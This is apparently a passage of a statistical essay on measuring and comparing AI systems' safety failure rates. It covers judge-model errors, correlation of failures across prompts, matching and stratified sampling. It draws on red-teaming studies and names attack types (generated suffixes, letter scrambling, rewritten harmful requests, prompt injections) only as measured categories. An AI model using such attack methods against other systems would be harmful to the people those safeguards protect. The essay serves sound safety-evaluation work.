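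Suppose the true rates are 4% for system A and 2% for system B, and the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 1% of safe ones from both. The reported rates are then 4.6% and 2.8%, so most of the difference remains. If the judge instead wrongly flags 4% of B's safe answers, B's reported rate rises to 5.7% and B looks less safe than A. If it wrongly flags about 2.8% of them, the two reported rates are equal. More prompts or answers would not correct either result.

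Kaplan relies on this cancellation when comparing a model before and after further training. The judge's biases cancel if they are the same both times, unless the change in behavior is entirely of a kind the judge can't detect. The biases are more likely to be the same for two versions of one model than for two companies' products. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges tested on one model's answers become less accurate on answers from other models, because the models phrase things differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

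The judge's errors may not cancel even when it is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Yet the measured failure rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge flags 90% of unsafe answers and 30% of safe answers from the first system, but 76% and 16% from the second.

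*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides data on how much of the judge's effect on scores cancels when models are compared. Six models each answered 400 harmful requests once, and one judge model scored the answers using 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. One model's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the version. The rankings were fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings.

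GLM-5's rate varied by about 19 points across versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 17. Their rates mostly rose and fell together, so the gap between them varied less, from −1.8 to 7.2 points. About half of the variation canceled, but not enough to establish which model was safer. The gap between Sonnet and GPT-4.1 ranged from 1.6 to 16.7 points, almost as widely as Sonnet's own rate, because GPT-4.1's rate hardly changed. Sonnet was less safe than GPT-4.1 under every version, but the size of the difference depended mainly on the wording.

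Errors that cancel on average can still add noise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, uses a group of judges that misses 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. It compares systems with a fixed reference to offset some of the error they share, but warns that errors may vary by system. If these error rates applied equally to both systems in the running example, the reported rates would be 39.7% and 38.8%, a difference of 0.9 points instead of the true 2. If the judges' mistakes on different answers were also independent, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 44,000 prompts instead of 581.

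### Correcting the judge's errors

If people label a sample of answers, the evaluator can estimate t and f and recover the true rate as (m − f)/(t − f). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this kind of correction. Estimating t and f once and using them for both systems can make the comparison worse if the judge's errors differ between the systems.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how a judge's errors can bias a comparison of two models, using biology questions with known answers. One model was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's uncorrected labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate, with a confidence interval from −17.3 to −7.9. Correcting both models with the same error rates changed the estimate to −33.0 points, because the correction divides by t − f, which magnifies any mismatch. Another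 method, using separate labels for each model, gave +14.9 points, which had the right sign, but its interval was still entirely above the true value. The judge was unusually poor at grading one of the models, and the task measured accuracy rather than safety. But even on mathematics questions, where the judge did better, a true difference of 0.3 points appeared as −4.6.

Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each system. When failures are rare, this takes many labels. With a false-alarm rate near 1%, checking 500 safe answers from each system would estimate the difference in false-alarm rates with a standard error of about 0.63 percentage points. The whole paired comparison in the running example has a smaller standard error, 0.54 points.

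It takes less work to have people read only the answers that the judge flags, which number 60 out of 2,000 in the example. If the readers are reliable, this removes the false alarms, and the only remaining errors are the unsafe answers that the judge missed. With true rates of 4% for A and 2% for B, those misses could reverse the expected ranking only if the share of unsafe answers that the judge caught was more than twice as high for B as for A.

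## How often do two systems fail on the same prompts?

Once the labels are reliable, the benefit of giving both systems the same prompts depends on the shared-failure correlation, which is the correlation across prompts between the two systems' recorded failures (0 or 1). If A fails at rate r_A, B fails at rate r_B, and both fail on a share j of the prompts, this correlation is

ρ = (j − r_A r_B) / √( r_A(1 − r_A) × r_B(1 − r_B) ).

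When the two rates are equal, pairing removes a fraction ρ of the variance of the difference. When they are unequal and ρ is positive, it removes a little less. In the running example, ρ is 0.0142/0.0274 = 0.52, and pairing removes 49% of the variance.

Kotawala's comparisons imply a typical correlation of about 0.53, but they come from tests of reasoning and arithmetic, on which models fail often. If two systems each fail on 2% of prompts, we would expect both to fail on 0.04% of prompts by chance. The formula subtracts this chance overlap, and what remains can be large or small at any failure rate.

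### Three ways to fail 2% of the time

Suppose A and B have the same failure probability p on each prompt, and each answers once. Their answers to a given prompt are independent, so their failures covary only because p differs between prompts. The covariance is Var(p), and the correlation is Var(p)/(r(1 − r)), where r is their shared failure rate across all prompts.

If every prompt fails with probability 0.02, Var(p) is zero and so is the correlation. If 2% of prompts always fail and the rest never do, the correlation is 1. Between these extremes, a convenient model for p is the Beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b) and its variance is r(1 − r)/(a + b + 1), so

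ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

The failure rate determines only the ratio of a to b. Their sum can take any positive value, so a rate of 2% is compatible with any correlation between 0 and 1. The table shows the average results expected from 1,000 prompts.

| How the 2% comes about | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Correlation | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails with probability 0.02 | 0.4 | 39.2 | 0 | 0.63 points |
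| Beta with a + b = 9 | 2.4 | 35.3 | 0.1 | 0.59 points |
| Beta with a + b = 1 | 10.2 | 19.6 | 0.5 | 0.44 points |
| 2% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When a + b is small, the failure probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. With a + b = 1, about 91% of prompts have a failure probability below 1%, while about 1.4% have one above 50% and produce about half of all failures. With a + b = 9, almost no prompt fails more than half the time, and the failures are spread over many prompts.

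### Wang's rule of thumb

Wang found that the case a + b = 1 describes tests of correctness well. Wang grouped models by accuracy, pooled their answers to each question, and compared the spread of question-level accuracies with a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the average accuracy. This distribution gives a correlation of 0.5, so pairing halves the variance of the difference, from 2p(1 − p) to about p(1 − p). This is the same as the variance of one model's score, so an analyst can use the standard error of a single score as a rough standard error for the paired difference.

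The rule gives the same answer whether p stands for accuracy or for the failure rate. In the running example, where the average failure rate is 3%, it gives √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points, which matches the direct calculation.

The rule fails when models guess. If two models pick at random among four options on every multiple-choice question, each has a 0.25 chance of answering each question correctly, and their results are uncorrelated. Wang also found that a + b tends to fall as accuracy rises, because better models get most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If this trend held for safety, two systems that rarely fail might have a correlation above 0.5.

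The Beta calculation also assumes that both systems have the same failure probability on every prompt. Without that assumption,

ρ = c × √(s_A × s_B),

where c is the correlation between p_A and p_B across prompts, and s_A and s_B are the shares of each system's single-answer variance that come from prompt variation. The shares measure how concentrated each system's failures are, and c measures how far the two systems agree about which prompts are risky. If both shares are 0.5 but c is only 0.6, the shared-failure correlation is 0.3. Two systems with highly concentrated failures would have no correlation at all if c were zero.

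### The ceiling when the rates differ

Two systems with different failure rates can't have a correlation of 1, because the less safe system must fail on some prompts where the other does not. Kotawala gives the highest possible value, which for r_A > r_B is

ρ_max = √( (1 − r_A) r_B / ( r_A (1 − r_B) ) ).

The correlation reaches this ceiling when A also fails on every prompt that B fails on. With rates of 4% and 1%, the ceiling is √(0.0096/0.0396), or 0.49. Pairing can then remove at most 40% of the variance, which lowers the standard error by 22%. With the running example's rates of 4% and 2%, the ceiling is 0.70. For rare failures, the ceiling is approximately √(r_B/r_A), so it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two rates.

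The overlap implied by a correlation of 0.49 therefore depends on the systems' failure rates. Two systems that each fail on 4% of prompts share about half their failures. If system A fails on 4% of prompts and system B on 1%, the same correlation means that A fails on every prompt where B does.

The ceiling is low only when one failure rate is much higher than the other, and pairing is less needed then. On 1,000 prompts, for example, a difference between 4% and 1% is more than four standard errors from zero even without pairing. Pairing matters most when the two rates are close, and the ceiling is then near 1.

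### Seven models on 6,000 prompts

Safety data can show how much of this range real systems cover. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on the same 6,000 prompts. The prompts were a mix of harmful instructions, prompt injections (text that tries to override a system's instructions) and ordinary requests. A language model judged whether each answer complied with a malicious intent. Failure rates ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.19% for the largest Gemma model.

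After dropping 56 answers without a clear label, Mishra and colleagues counted 1,535 failures on 509 prompts. Exactly one of the seven models failed on each of 159 prompts, and all seven failed on 18 (3.5%). Because so few prompts made all seven fail, they conclude that harmful answers are often specific to one model.

That percentage makes the overlap look smaller than it is. The safest model failed on only about 90 prompts, so all seven could have failed together on at most about 90. Even if each model had failed on every prompt that any safer model failed on, all seven would have failed on only about 24% of the prompts with a failure. Comparing the results with independent failures is more informative. If the seven models had failed independently at their own rates, about 1,370 prompts would have produced at least one failure, and practically none would have produced seven. The observed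 failures occurred on only 509 prompts.

Mishra and colleagues do not calculate how often two models failed on the same prompt, but their counts are enough to bound it. The bounds below, and the savings derived from them, are new calculations that do not appear in their paper. Seven models form 21 pairs, and on a prompt where k models fail, k(k − 1)/2 of those pairs fail together.

| Models that failed | Prompts | Failures | Joint failures, summed over pairs |
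|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,491 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 159 | 159 | 0 |
| Two to six | 332 | 1,250 | 1,758 to 2,317 |
| All seven | 18 | 126 | 378 |
| Total | 6,000 | 1,535 | 2,136 to 2,695 |

The only uncertainty is how the 1,250 failures in the third row were spread over 332 prompts. The number of joint failures is smallest if they were spread as evenly as possible, with three failures on 78 prompts and four on 254. It is largest if as many prompts as possible had either two failures or six. The upper bound also accounts for the 43 prompts that had exactly three failures because all three Gemma models failed and no other model did.

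Dividing by 21 × 6,000 gives an average joint failure rate between 1.70% and 2.14%. Independent failures would give about 0.13%, so the average covariance is between 0.0157 and 0.0201. The average variance of one model's outcome is 0.0349. Pairing subtracts twice the covariance from a sum of two variances, so averaged over all the pairs it removes between

0.0157/0.0349 = 45% and 0.0201/0.0349 = 58%

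of the variance. The standard error falls by 26–35%. With these failure rates, even the greatest possible overlap would remove only about 68% of the variance, so the models' failures overlapped about two thirds as much as they could have, or more. Wang's rule predicts a saving of 50% for equal rates, which lies inside the bounds.

Models from different families also tend to fail on the same prompts, which matters to an evaluator comparing two companies' systems. In five of the 21 pairs, both models come from the same family. Even if those five pairs overlapped as much as their failure rates allow, leaving as little overlap as possible for the other 16, pairing would still remove at least about 28% of the variance for those 16.

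Mishra and colleagues see the 43 Gemma-only prompts as a sign of shared training data and methods. This is plausible, but the three Gemma models also had the three highest failure rates. If the prompts had the same order of risk for all seven models, and the models differed only in the level of risk at which they failed, some prompts would still cause only the three least safe models to fail.

### How far to trust the estimate

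Of the 6,000 prompts, 2,822 were benign. Easy prompts can inflate a correlation because both systems pass them. If none of the benign prompts produced a failure and the evaluator drops them all, the saving becomes 43–57%, so including them makes little difference here.

The counts appear to rest on a single answer from each model to each prompt. That is the right basis for predicting the error of a test with one answer per prompt, but it doesn't show every prompt a model can fail on. Larsen found that judging by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of harmful requests. Other models would probably fail on some of the 159 prompts that only one model failed on if they answered a second time.

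The judge is a more serious concern because one model labeled all the answers. If it tended to mislabel a certain kind of safe answer as harmful, and several models gave that kind of answer to the same prompts, the false alarms would look like shared failures. Labeling errors that were independent across answers would instead make the overlap look smaller.

Two people checked 1,050 answers, including 163 that the judge had flagged. The published agreement rates and totals imply that one person considered 25 of those 163 safe and the other considered 69 safe. The flagged share in this sample, 15.5%, is about four times the share in the full data, so the sample can't have been a simple random draw, and the judge's error rates in it don't apply directly to the full data. Because the judge may have mislabeled some answers, the true overlap could lie outside the calculated bounds.

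All seven models are also fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Larger commercial systems may share fewer weaknesses, or more.

### When failures are common

High failure rates do not guarantee a higher correlation between systems' failures. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested three models on 480 adversarial prompts that varied in language and in whether they referred to the past or the future. The models gave unsafe answers 64.8% of the time, and all three failed on 200 of the prompts (41.7%).

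Three independent models that each failed 64.8% of the time would all fail on 27% of prompts, so some of this overlap is expected by chance, and it can't be compared directly with the 18 prompts out of 6,000. The counting method above gives between 653 and 766 joint failures across the three pairs of models. If the three had similar failure rates, the average correlation between their failures was between 0.15 and 0.49, and pairing would remove 15% to 49% of the variance. Almost all of this range is below the reductions calculated for the seven models, whose failures were about eighteen times rarer.

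The opposite mistake is to treat a large excess over chance as a large correlation. For two systems with the same failure rate r, the joint failure rate divided by the rate expected under independence is

1 + ρ(1 − r)/r.

If r is 0.1% and ρ is 0.01, joint failures are 11 times as common as they would be if the two systems failed independently, but pairing removes only 1% of the variance.

Studies of software reliability often report the ratio of observed shared failures to the number expected if versions failed independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of a program, written by AI agents, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected under independence. The excess is far too large to be due to chance, and it matters when one version is meant to catch another's mistakes. But it does not show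 that pairing would make a comparison of two versions much more precise.

### How concentrated one system's failures are

Repeated answers from one system give direct evidence of how concentrated its failures are on particular prompts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked two models with 159 harmful requests, making 10,000 attempts per request. They used three automated attacks and two judges, and fitted a Beta distribution to the success probabilities for each of the 12 combinations of model, attack and judge. Nine of the 12 fits passed a statistical test.

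The value 1/(a + b + 1) is the correlation between two attempts on the same request, whether they come from one system or from two identical copies of it. If each copy gets K attempts per request and the evaluator averages them, the correlation between the averages rises to K/(K + a + b). The table shows both correlations, calculated from the fits for one judge.

| Attack | Model | Average success rate | a + b | Correlation, one attempt | Correlation, ten attempts |
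|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes written by a trained model | GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Suffixes written by a trained model | Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 2.11 | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| Random scrambling of letters | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 2.51 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| Random scrambling of letters | Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 15.12 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Requests rewritten by a trained model | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 4.93 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
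| Requests rewritten by a trained model | Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 6.19 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The single-attempt correlation is lowest where failures are rarest, with either judge. This is the reverse of what Wang's trend would suggest for safe systems. At a failure rate of about 5%, the correlation is also far below the values implied by Mishra and colleagues' counts, even though two copies of one model should agree more about which prompts are risky than two different models would.

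Differences in study design could explain much of the gap. Feng and colleagues drew a new attack text for every attempt, so differences between texts counted as chance. If an evaluator sent the same text to both systems, those differences would affect both systems' results, and the correlation would be higher. Feng and colleagues also used only harmful requests from a single collection, while Mishra and colleagues combined several sources that probably varied more in difficulty. The mix of prompts in a test may therefore affect the correlation as much as the systems do.

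Other experiments with plain requests suggest that failures are concentrated on fewer requests. Larsen's four models fully complied at least once in 454 of about 3,500 combinations of model and request. Among those 454, the median expected number of attempts before the first compliance was two. So when a model failed on a request at all, it often failed about half the time. However, Larsen collected only 20 answers per request and would have missed many requests with a very low failure probability.

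*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Depending on the model, 6–60 times as many requests got at least one harmful answer as when the model answered each request only once. For many requests, the chance of a harmful answer was low but not zero.

This long tail need not reduce the correlation much, because very unlikely failures add little to the failure rate. Suppose 1.5% of prompts always fail and another 50% fail once in a thousand attempts. More than half of the prompts can then produce a failure, yet the correlation between two identical systems is still 0.97.

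On math problems, a few inputs can account for most rare failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several word problems by changing names and numbers. In three combinations of model and problem, a single value of one variable accounted for 81–86% of the failures. For example, one model usually went wrong when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the majority vote over repeated answers was wrong, which excludes occasional mistakes and makes the remaining failures look more concentrated.

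One of the three models in these examples made a mistake in converting units, and the other two made mistakes in different multiplications. These examples show how two systems could both have concentrated failures and still share few of them. They don't show whether the other models would have failed on the same values, because each example came from a different problem.

### How far systems agree about risky prompts

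In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models at up to four sampling settings each, giving 61 configurations with failure rates between 2.3% and 28.1%. Each configuration answered 3,150 prompts in ten languages ten times.

When the same model was run at different sampling settings, its labels agreed with a kappa between 0.48 and 0.76. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and is close to the correlation when failure rates are similar. DeepSeek's model had a kappa of 0.60 even though it failed only about 3% of the time, which is further evidence that rare failures can be strongly correlated. If each label combined several answers, agreement between single answers would be lower.

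Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the failures of one company's models from those of the other companies' models. For each prompt in each language, they used the other models' failure rate as the predicted risk. Given one unsafe and one safe answer from the company left out, this method assigned the higher risk to the unsafe one about 86% of the time. Models from different companies therefore tend to fail on the same prompts, though the agreement is far from complete. When 18 categories of harm were ranked by failure rate for each of the 61 configurations, the agreement among the rankings was 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

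Item response theory, a method from educational testing, combines agreement and concentration in one model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) models the probability of a safe answer as

P(safe) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the system's overall safety and b is the prompt's difficulty. The parameter a, called discrimination, measures how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. (These a and b are unrelated to the Beta parameters.) Two systems with the same θ have the same failure probability on every prompt, so in this model they agree completely about risk.

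The correlation between their failures then depends on the prompts' discrimination, a. If a prompt's difficulty is one unit above both systems' θ and a = 4, each system fails with probability 0.98, and the two nearly always fail together. With a = 0.5, that probability drops to 0.62, and often only one system fails. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that discrimination varies substantially between safety prompts, so the choice of prompts affects the correlation even when their average difficulty stays the same.

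One much larger dataset, from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), contains answers from up to 192 models on eight safety tests, and 169 models completed all eight. An analyst who had the result for each prompt could calculate the shared-failure correlation for thousands of pairs of models. The study took one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0, which can turn variation between answers to the same prompt into variation between prompts, so these correlations might be higher than at a normal temperature.

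An evaluator planning a new test can estimate the correlation from a pilot, but the estimate will be rough when failures are rare. In the running example, which has 15 joint failures and 30 discordant prompts, the estimate is 0.52 with a standard error of about 0.08. A pilot of 200 prompts would produce about three joint failures on average, and the standard error would be about 0.17. This uncertainty affects only the choice of how many prompts to use, because after the test the evaluator can calculate the standard error of the difference from the discordant prompts without estimating the correlation.

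## When a baseline difficulty score adds precision

Matching prompts by a baseline difficulty score cancels only the difficulty that the score captures, unlike giving both systems the same prompts. However, if each system gets different prompts matched by score, the same number of answers covers twice as many prompts, which might make up for the weaker match. An evaluator who gives both systems the same prompts can also use the score to choose which prompts to include.

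### Matching compared with using the same prompts

If the evaluator has a fixed supply of prompts, such as a set written by experts, and can easily collect answers, then giving every prompt to both systems is at least as precise as matching prompts by difficulty, however good the difficulty score is.

To see why, suppose both systems have answered both prompts in a matched pair, i and j. If the coin toss assigns i to A and j to B, the estimate is A's outcome on i minus B's outcome on j. If it assigns them the other way, the estimate is A's outcome on j minus B's outcome on i. The average of these two estimates is the same-prompt estimate, which is the average difference between A and B on the two prompts, so the coin toss only adds error.

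In the running example, a matched comparison of 1,000 prompts would give 500 to each system. With a difficulty score that captures half of the covariance between the systems' failures, the standard error would be about 0.92 percentage points, compared with 0.54 if both systems answered all 1,000.

Matching is more likely to reduce the error when prompts are plentiful but answers are scarce. Suppose each system gives n answers in total. As before, using the same prompts lowers the variance of the difference by 2Cov(p_A, p_B)/n. By Bai's formula, matching on a score X lowers it by ½Var(E[p_A + p_B | X])/n.

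These two reductions are easy to compare if both systems have the same prompt variation, V, and respond alike to the score, meaning that their expected failure probabilities rise by the same amount as the score rises. Let R² be the share of each system's prompt variation that the score explains, and let c be the correlation between p_A and p_B across prompts. The expected sum E[p_A + p_B | X] then has variance 4R²V, and the covariance is cV, so

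reduction from matching = 2R²V/n

reduction from using the same prompts = 2cV/n.

Matching is better only if R², the share of each system's variation across prompts that the score explains, is greater than c, the correlation between the two systems' failure probabilities.

Suppose each system gives 1,000 answers and fails on 4% of prompts. Suppose also that prompt variation makes up half of the single-answer variance, c is 0.7, and R² is 0.5.

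| Design | Prompts | Variance removed | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched prompts | 2,000 | 0 | 0.88 points |
| Matched prompts, R² = 0.5 | 2,000 | 25% | 0.76 points |
| Same prompts | 1,000 | 35% | 0.71 points |
| Matched prompts, perfect score | 2,000 | 42.5% | 0.66 points |

Even the perfect score in the last row, which predicts p_A + p_B exactly for every prompt, lowers the standard error by only 6% compared with using the same prompts.

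### Why the score seldom explains enough

Each system's failure probability is a part that the score predicts plus a leftover part. If both systems respond alike to the score, their predicted parts are the same apart from a constant, and the covariance of those parts is R²V. The total covariance is cV, so the covariance of the leftovers is (c − R²)V. R² can exceed c only if the leftovers have negative covariance, which means that among prompts with the same score, the ones that are riskier for A would have to tend to be safer for B.

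Matching by difficulty could be more precise than using the same prompts if two developers had trained their systems to refuse different things. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard, and half of the hard ones concern fraud and half concern weapons. System A fails on 40% of the hard fraud prompts and never on weapons, B does the reverse, and neither fails on easy prompts, so each has a failure rate of 2%. With 1,000 answers from each system, giving them different prompts matched by difficulty yields a standard error of 0.57 percentage points for the difference in failure rates. Using the same prompts yields 0.63, which is no better than leaving the prompts unmatched.

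More often, a score will miss some of the difficulty that the two systems share. In the example with c = 0.7 and R² = 0.5, the parts of the two systems' results that the score doesn't explain have a correlation of 0.4. Same-prompt pairing cancels this remaining shared difficulty, but matching on the score does not.

The score usually comes from an older system, which makes R² > c even less likely. Suppose the score is that system's true failure probability on each prompt, and the failure probabilities of any two of the three systems have a correlation of c. If the relationship is linear, the score explains a fraction c² of the prompt variation, which is less than c when c is between 0 and 1. For example, if c is 0.7, R² is 0.49.

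Averaging the failure probabilities of M older systems raises R² to

Mc²/(1 + (M − 1)c).

With c = 0.7, this is 0.61 for three systems and 0.67 for ten. It approaches 0.7 as M grows but never exceeds it. If the older systems resemble A and B no more than A and B resemble each other, matching on their results can't reduce the error more than giving A and B the same prompts does. Earlier versions of A and B might provide a better score, since their results could show where each system is weak.

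Evidence on c is limited, but when the shared-failure correlation is positive, c is at least that large. The seven open models that Mishra and colleagues tested failed on enough of the same prompts to imply an average c of roughly 0.45 or more. To add precision there, a difficulty score would have had to explain at least about 45% of the variation across prompts, and more if the models' answers varied much from one attempt to the next.

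Matching also needs twice as many prompts as giving both systems the same ones. Suppose writing and checking a prompt costs as much as ten answers from each system. If one unit is the cost of one answer from each system, n answers per system cost 11n units with the same prompts and 21n with matched ones. On an equal budget, matching on even the perfect score in the table would therefore give a standard error of 0.92 points instead of 0.66, which is larger than the 0.71 from using the same prompts.

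### The reliability of the score

An evaluator can only estimate the older system's failure probability, q, from a limited number of answers. Suppose q follows a Beta(a, b) distribution across prompts, with mean m, and the score s is the share of K answers that are unsafe. The variance of the score is Var(q), the variance of the true probabilities, plus E[q(1 − q)]/K from chance variation in the K answers. For a Beta distribution, this chance variation equals (a + b)Var(q)/K. The reliability of the score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between prompts:

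reliability = Var(q)/Var(s) = 1/(1 + (a + b)/K) = K/(K + a + b).

| Answers per prompt, K | Reliability, a + b = 1 | Reliability, a + b = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

A few answers per prompt are enough when the older system's failures are concentrated on a few prompts (a small a + b), but they provide little information when its failures are spread over many.

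If the new systems' failure probabilities rise in a straight line with q, the R² of the noisy score is the R² of q multiplied by the score's reliability. Suppose q would explain 80% of the prompt variation and c is 0.7, so that matching on q would beat using the same prompts. Matching on the noisy score would do so only if its R² exceeded 0.7, which requires a reliability above 0.875. That takes more than 7 answers per prompt when a + b is 1, and more than 63 when it is 9. Scoring 2,000 prompts would need more than 14,000 answers in the first case and more than 126,000 in the second, while the comparison itself uses only 2,000. The score is practical only if the answers already exist or come from a much cheaper system.

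Noise also causes regression to the mean. Prompts with extreme scores tend to have less extreme failure probabilities, because luck contributed to the scores. In the Beta model, the expected failure probability of a prompt with score s is

E[q | s] = m + (s − m) × K/(K + a + b).

Suppose the average failure rate is 4%, a + b is 9, and each prompt gets five answers. A prompt with two unsafe answers scores 40%, but the older system's expected failure rate on it in a new test is only about 17%. For a prompt with no unsafe answers, the expected rate is 2.6%.

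Regression to the mean does not bias a matched comparison if the difficulty scores come from a third system and prompts are randomly assigned to the two systems being tested, because both are then equally likely to get a prompt whose score was too high. Regression to the mean still makes the matches worse, because two prompts with equal scores may differ considerably in difficulty.

### Choosing prompts on which one system has failed

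Testing only prompts that have already produced an unsafe answer, to save money, causes serious bias if that answer came from one of the systems being compared.

A developer might collect prompts on which version 1 of a system failed once, then give them to version 2. If failure probabilities across all prompts follow a Beta(a, b) distribution with a mean of 4% and a + b = 1, the collected prompts have an expected failure probability of (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), or 52%. Even an exact copy of version 1 would therefore fail on only about 52% of them, and the developer could mistake the drop from 100% for an improvement.

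Collecting new answers from both versions solves this problem for identical copies, since both would then fail 52% of the time. It does not solve it for different systems. Suppose B has the same distribution of failure probabilities as A, but the correlation between them is 0.7. On prompts where A once failed, B's expected failure rate is

m + c × Var(p)/m = 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.0192/0.04 = 37.6%.

A would appear about 14 percentage points less safe than B, although both have a failure rate of 4% over all prompts, because choosing prompts on which A failed selects for A's particular weaknesses as well as those it shares with B. Adding more prompts chosen this way would make the false difference look more certain. A difficulty score from an older version of A would have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the two versions probably share weaknesses that B lacks.

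The evaluator can still use A's earlier failures by sampling the other prompts too and weighting the results. In the example, A failed earlier on 4% of prompts. On the other 96%, its failure rate in a new test would be 2.0%, and B's would be 2.6%. Weighting the two groups by their sizes gives

A: 0.04 × 52% + 0.96 × 2.0% = 4.0%

B: 0.04 × 37.6% + 0.96 × 2.6% = 4.0%.

The bias disappears because every prompt has a known chance of entering the test and the answers used to form the groups do not count toward the result.

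### Choosing which prompts both systems answer

Weighted sampling of this kind is also the main way for a difficulty score to improve a same-prompt comparison. Let d be the difference between the two systems' results on a prompt. Suppose group h contains a share W_h of the prompt population, with an average difference of D_h and a variance of σ_h² within the group. The total variance of d is

Var(d) = Σ W_h σ_h² + Σ W_h (D_h − D)²,

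where D is the overall average difference. With simple random sampling, both terms contribute to the error. In stratified sampling with proportional allocation, the evaluator draws from each group in proportion to its size, which removes the second term.

Proportional sampling therefore helps only if the average *difference* between the systems varies with the score. If difficulty affects A and B equally, D_h is the same in every group and the gain is zero, even if the score predicts each system's failures very well. Testing both systems on the same prompts has already removed that shared effect. Grouping by topic or language might predict the difference better if one system handles some topics or languages especially badly.

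*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives a similar result for trials with two treatment groups. A language model scores every essay in the trial, people score a sample, and the researchers use the human scores to correct the model's errors. Dividing the essays into groups helps when the model's average error differs between those groups. Variation in the essay scores themselves doesn't matter, because the language model's scores already account for it.

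A worked example shows how much the choice of sample sizes matters. Suppose 90% of prompts are easy and 10% are hard. On easy prompts, both systems fail 0.1% of the time and the variance of d is about 0.002. On hard prompts, A fails 20% of the time and B 10%, and the variance of d is 0.15. The overall difference is 0.1 × 10, or 1 percentage point. The total variance is

(0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.15) + (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.09²) = 0.0168 + 0.0009 = 0.0177.

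Proportional sampling removes only the 0.0009, or about 5% of the variance. The hard prompts produce most of the remaining variance but make up only a tenth of the sample.

Neyman allocation samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Here the products are 0.9 × √0.002 = 0.040 for easy prompts and 0.1 × √0.15 = 0.039 for hard ones, so the evaluator draws about equal numbers of each. The variance is then the square of the sum of these products, divided by the total number of prompts. The table shows the results for 1,000 prompts.

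| Sampling | Easy prompts | Hard prompts | Variance × 1,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | about 900 | about 100 | 0.0177 | 0.42 points |
| Proportional | 900 | 100 | 0.0168 | 0.41 points |
| Neyman | 510 | 490 | 0.0062 | 0.25 points |

Neyman allocation cuts the variance by about 65%. Simple random sampling would need about 2,840 prompts for the same precision.

The evaluator must then reweight the results, because hard prompts make up 49% of this sample but only 10% of the population. A would fail on about 98 of the 490 hard prompts and B on about 49, and each would fail on perhaps one easy prompt or none. The unweighted difference is about 4.9 points. The correct estimate weights the difference in each group by that group's share of the population:

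0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 point.

The population shares have to come from outside the sample. If hard prompts were really 5% of the population, the true difference would be 0.5 points, and the evaluator could not detect the mistake from the answers. An evaluator who can score prompts easily can estimate the shares from a much larger pool. With 10,000 scored prompts, uncertainty about the shares would add only about 1% to the variance. An evaluator cannot estimate the shares from a hand-assembled collection of difficult prompts.

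### When unequal sampling backfires

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of d in each group, which is unknown before the test. An older system's failure rate in the group, q, is a rough guide, because the variance of d tends to rise with q(1 − q). Suppose the older system fails on 0.1% of the easy prompts and 15% of the hard ones. Using √(q(1 − q)) in place of the true standard deviation gives 443 easy and 557 hard prompts, and the variance of the resulting estimate is less than 2% above the minimum.

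Overconfidence about easy prompts is much more harmful. An evaluator who thought easy prompts almost never cause failures might include only 50 of them and 950 hard ones. The standard error would be 0.58 points, which is worse than with simple random sampling. Each easy prompt would then represent 1.8% of the population, so a single unexpected failure would move the estimate by 1.8 points.

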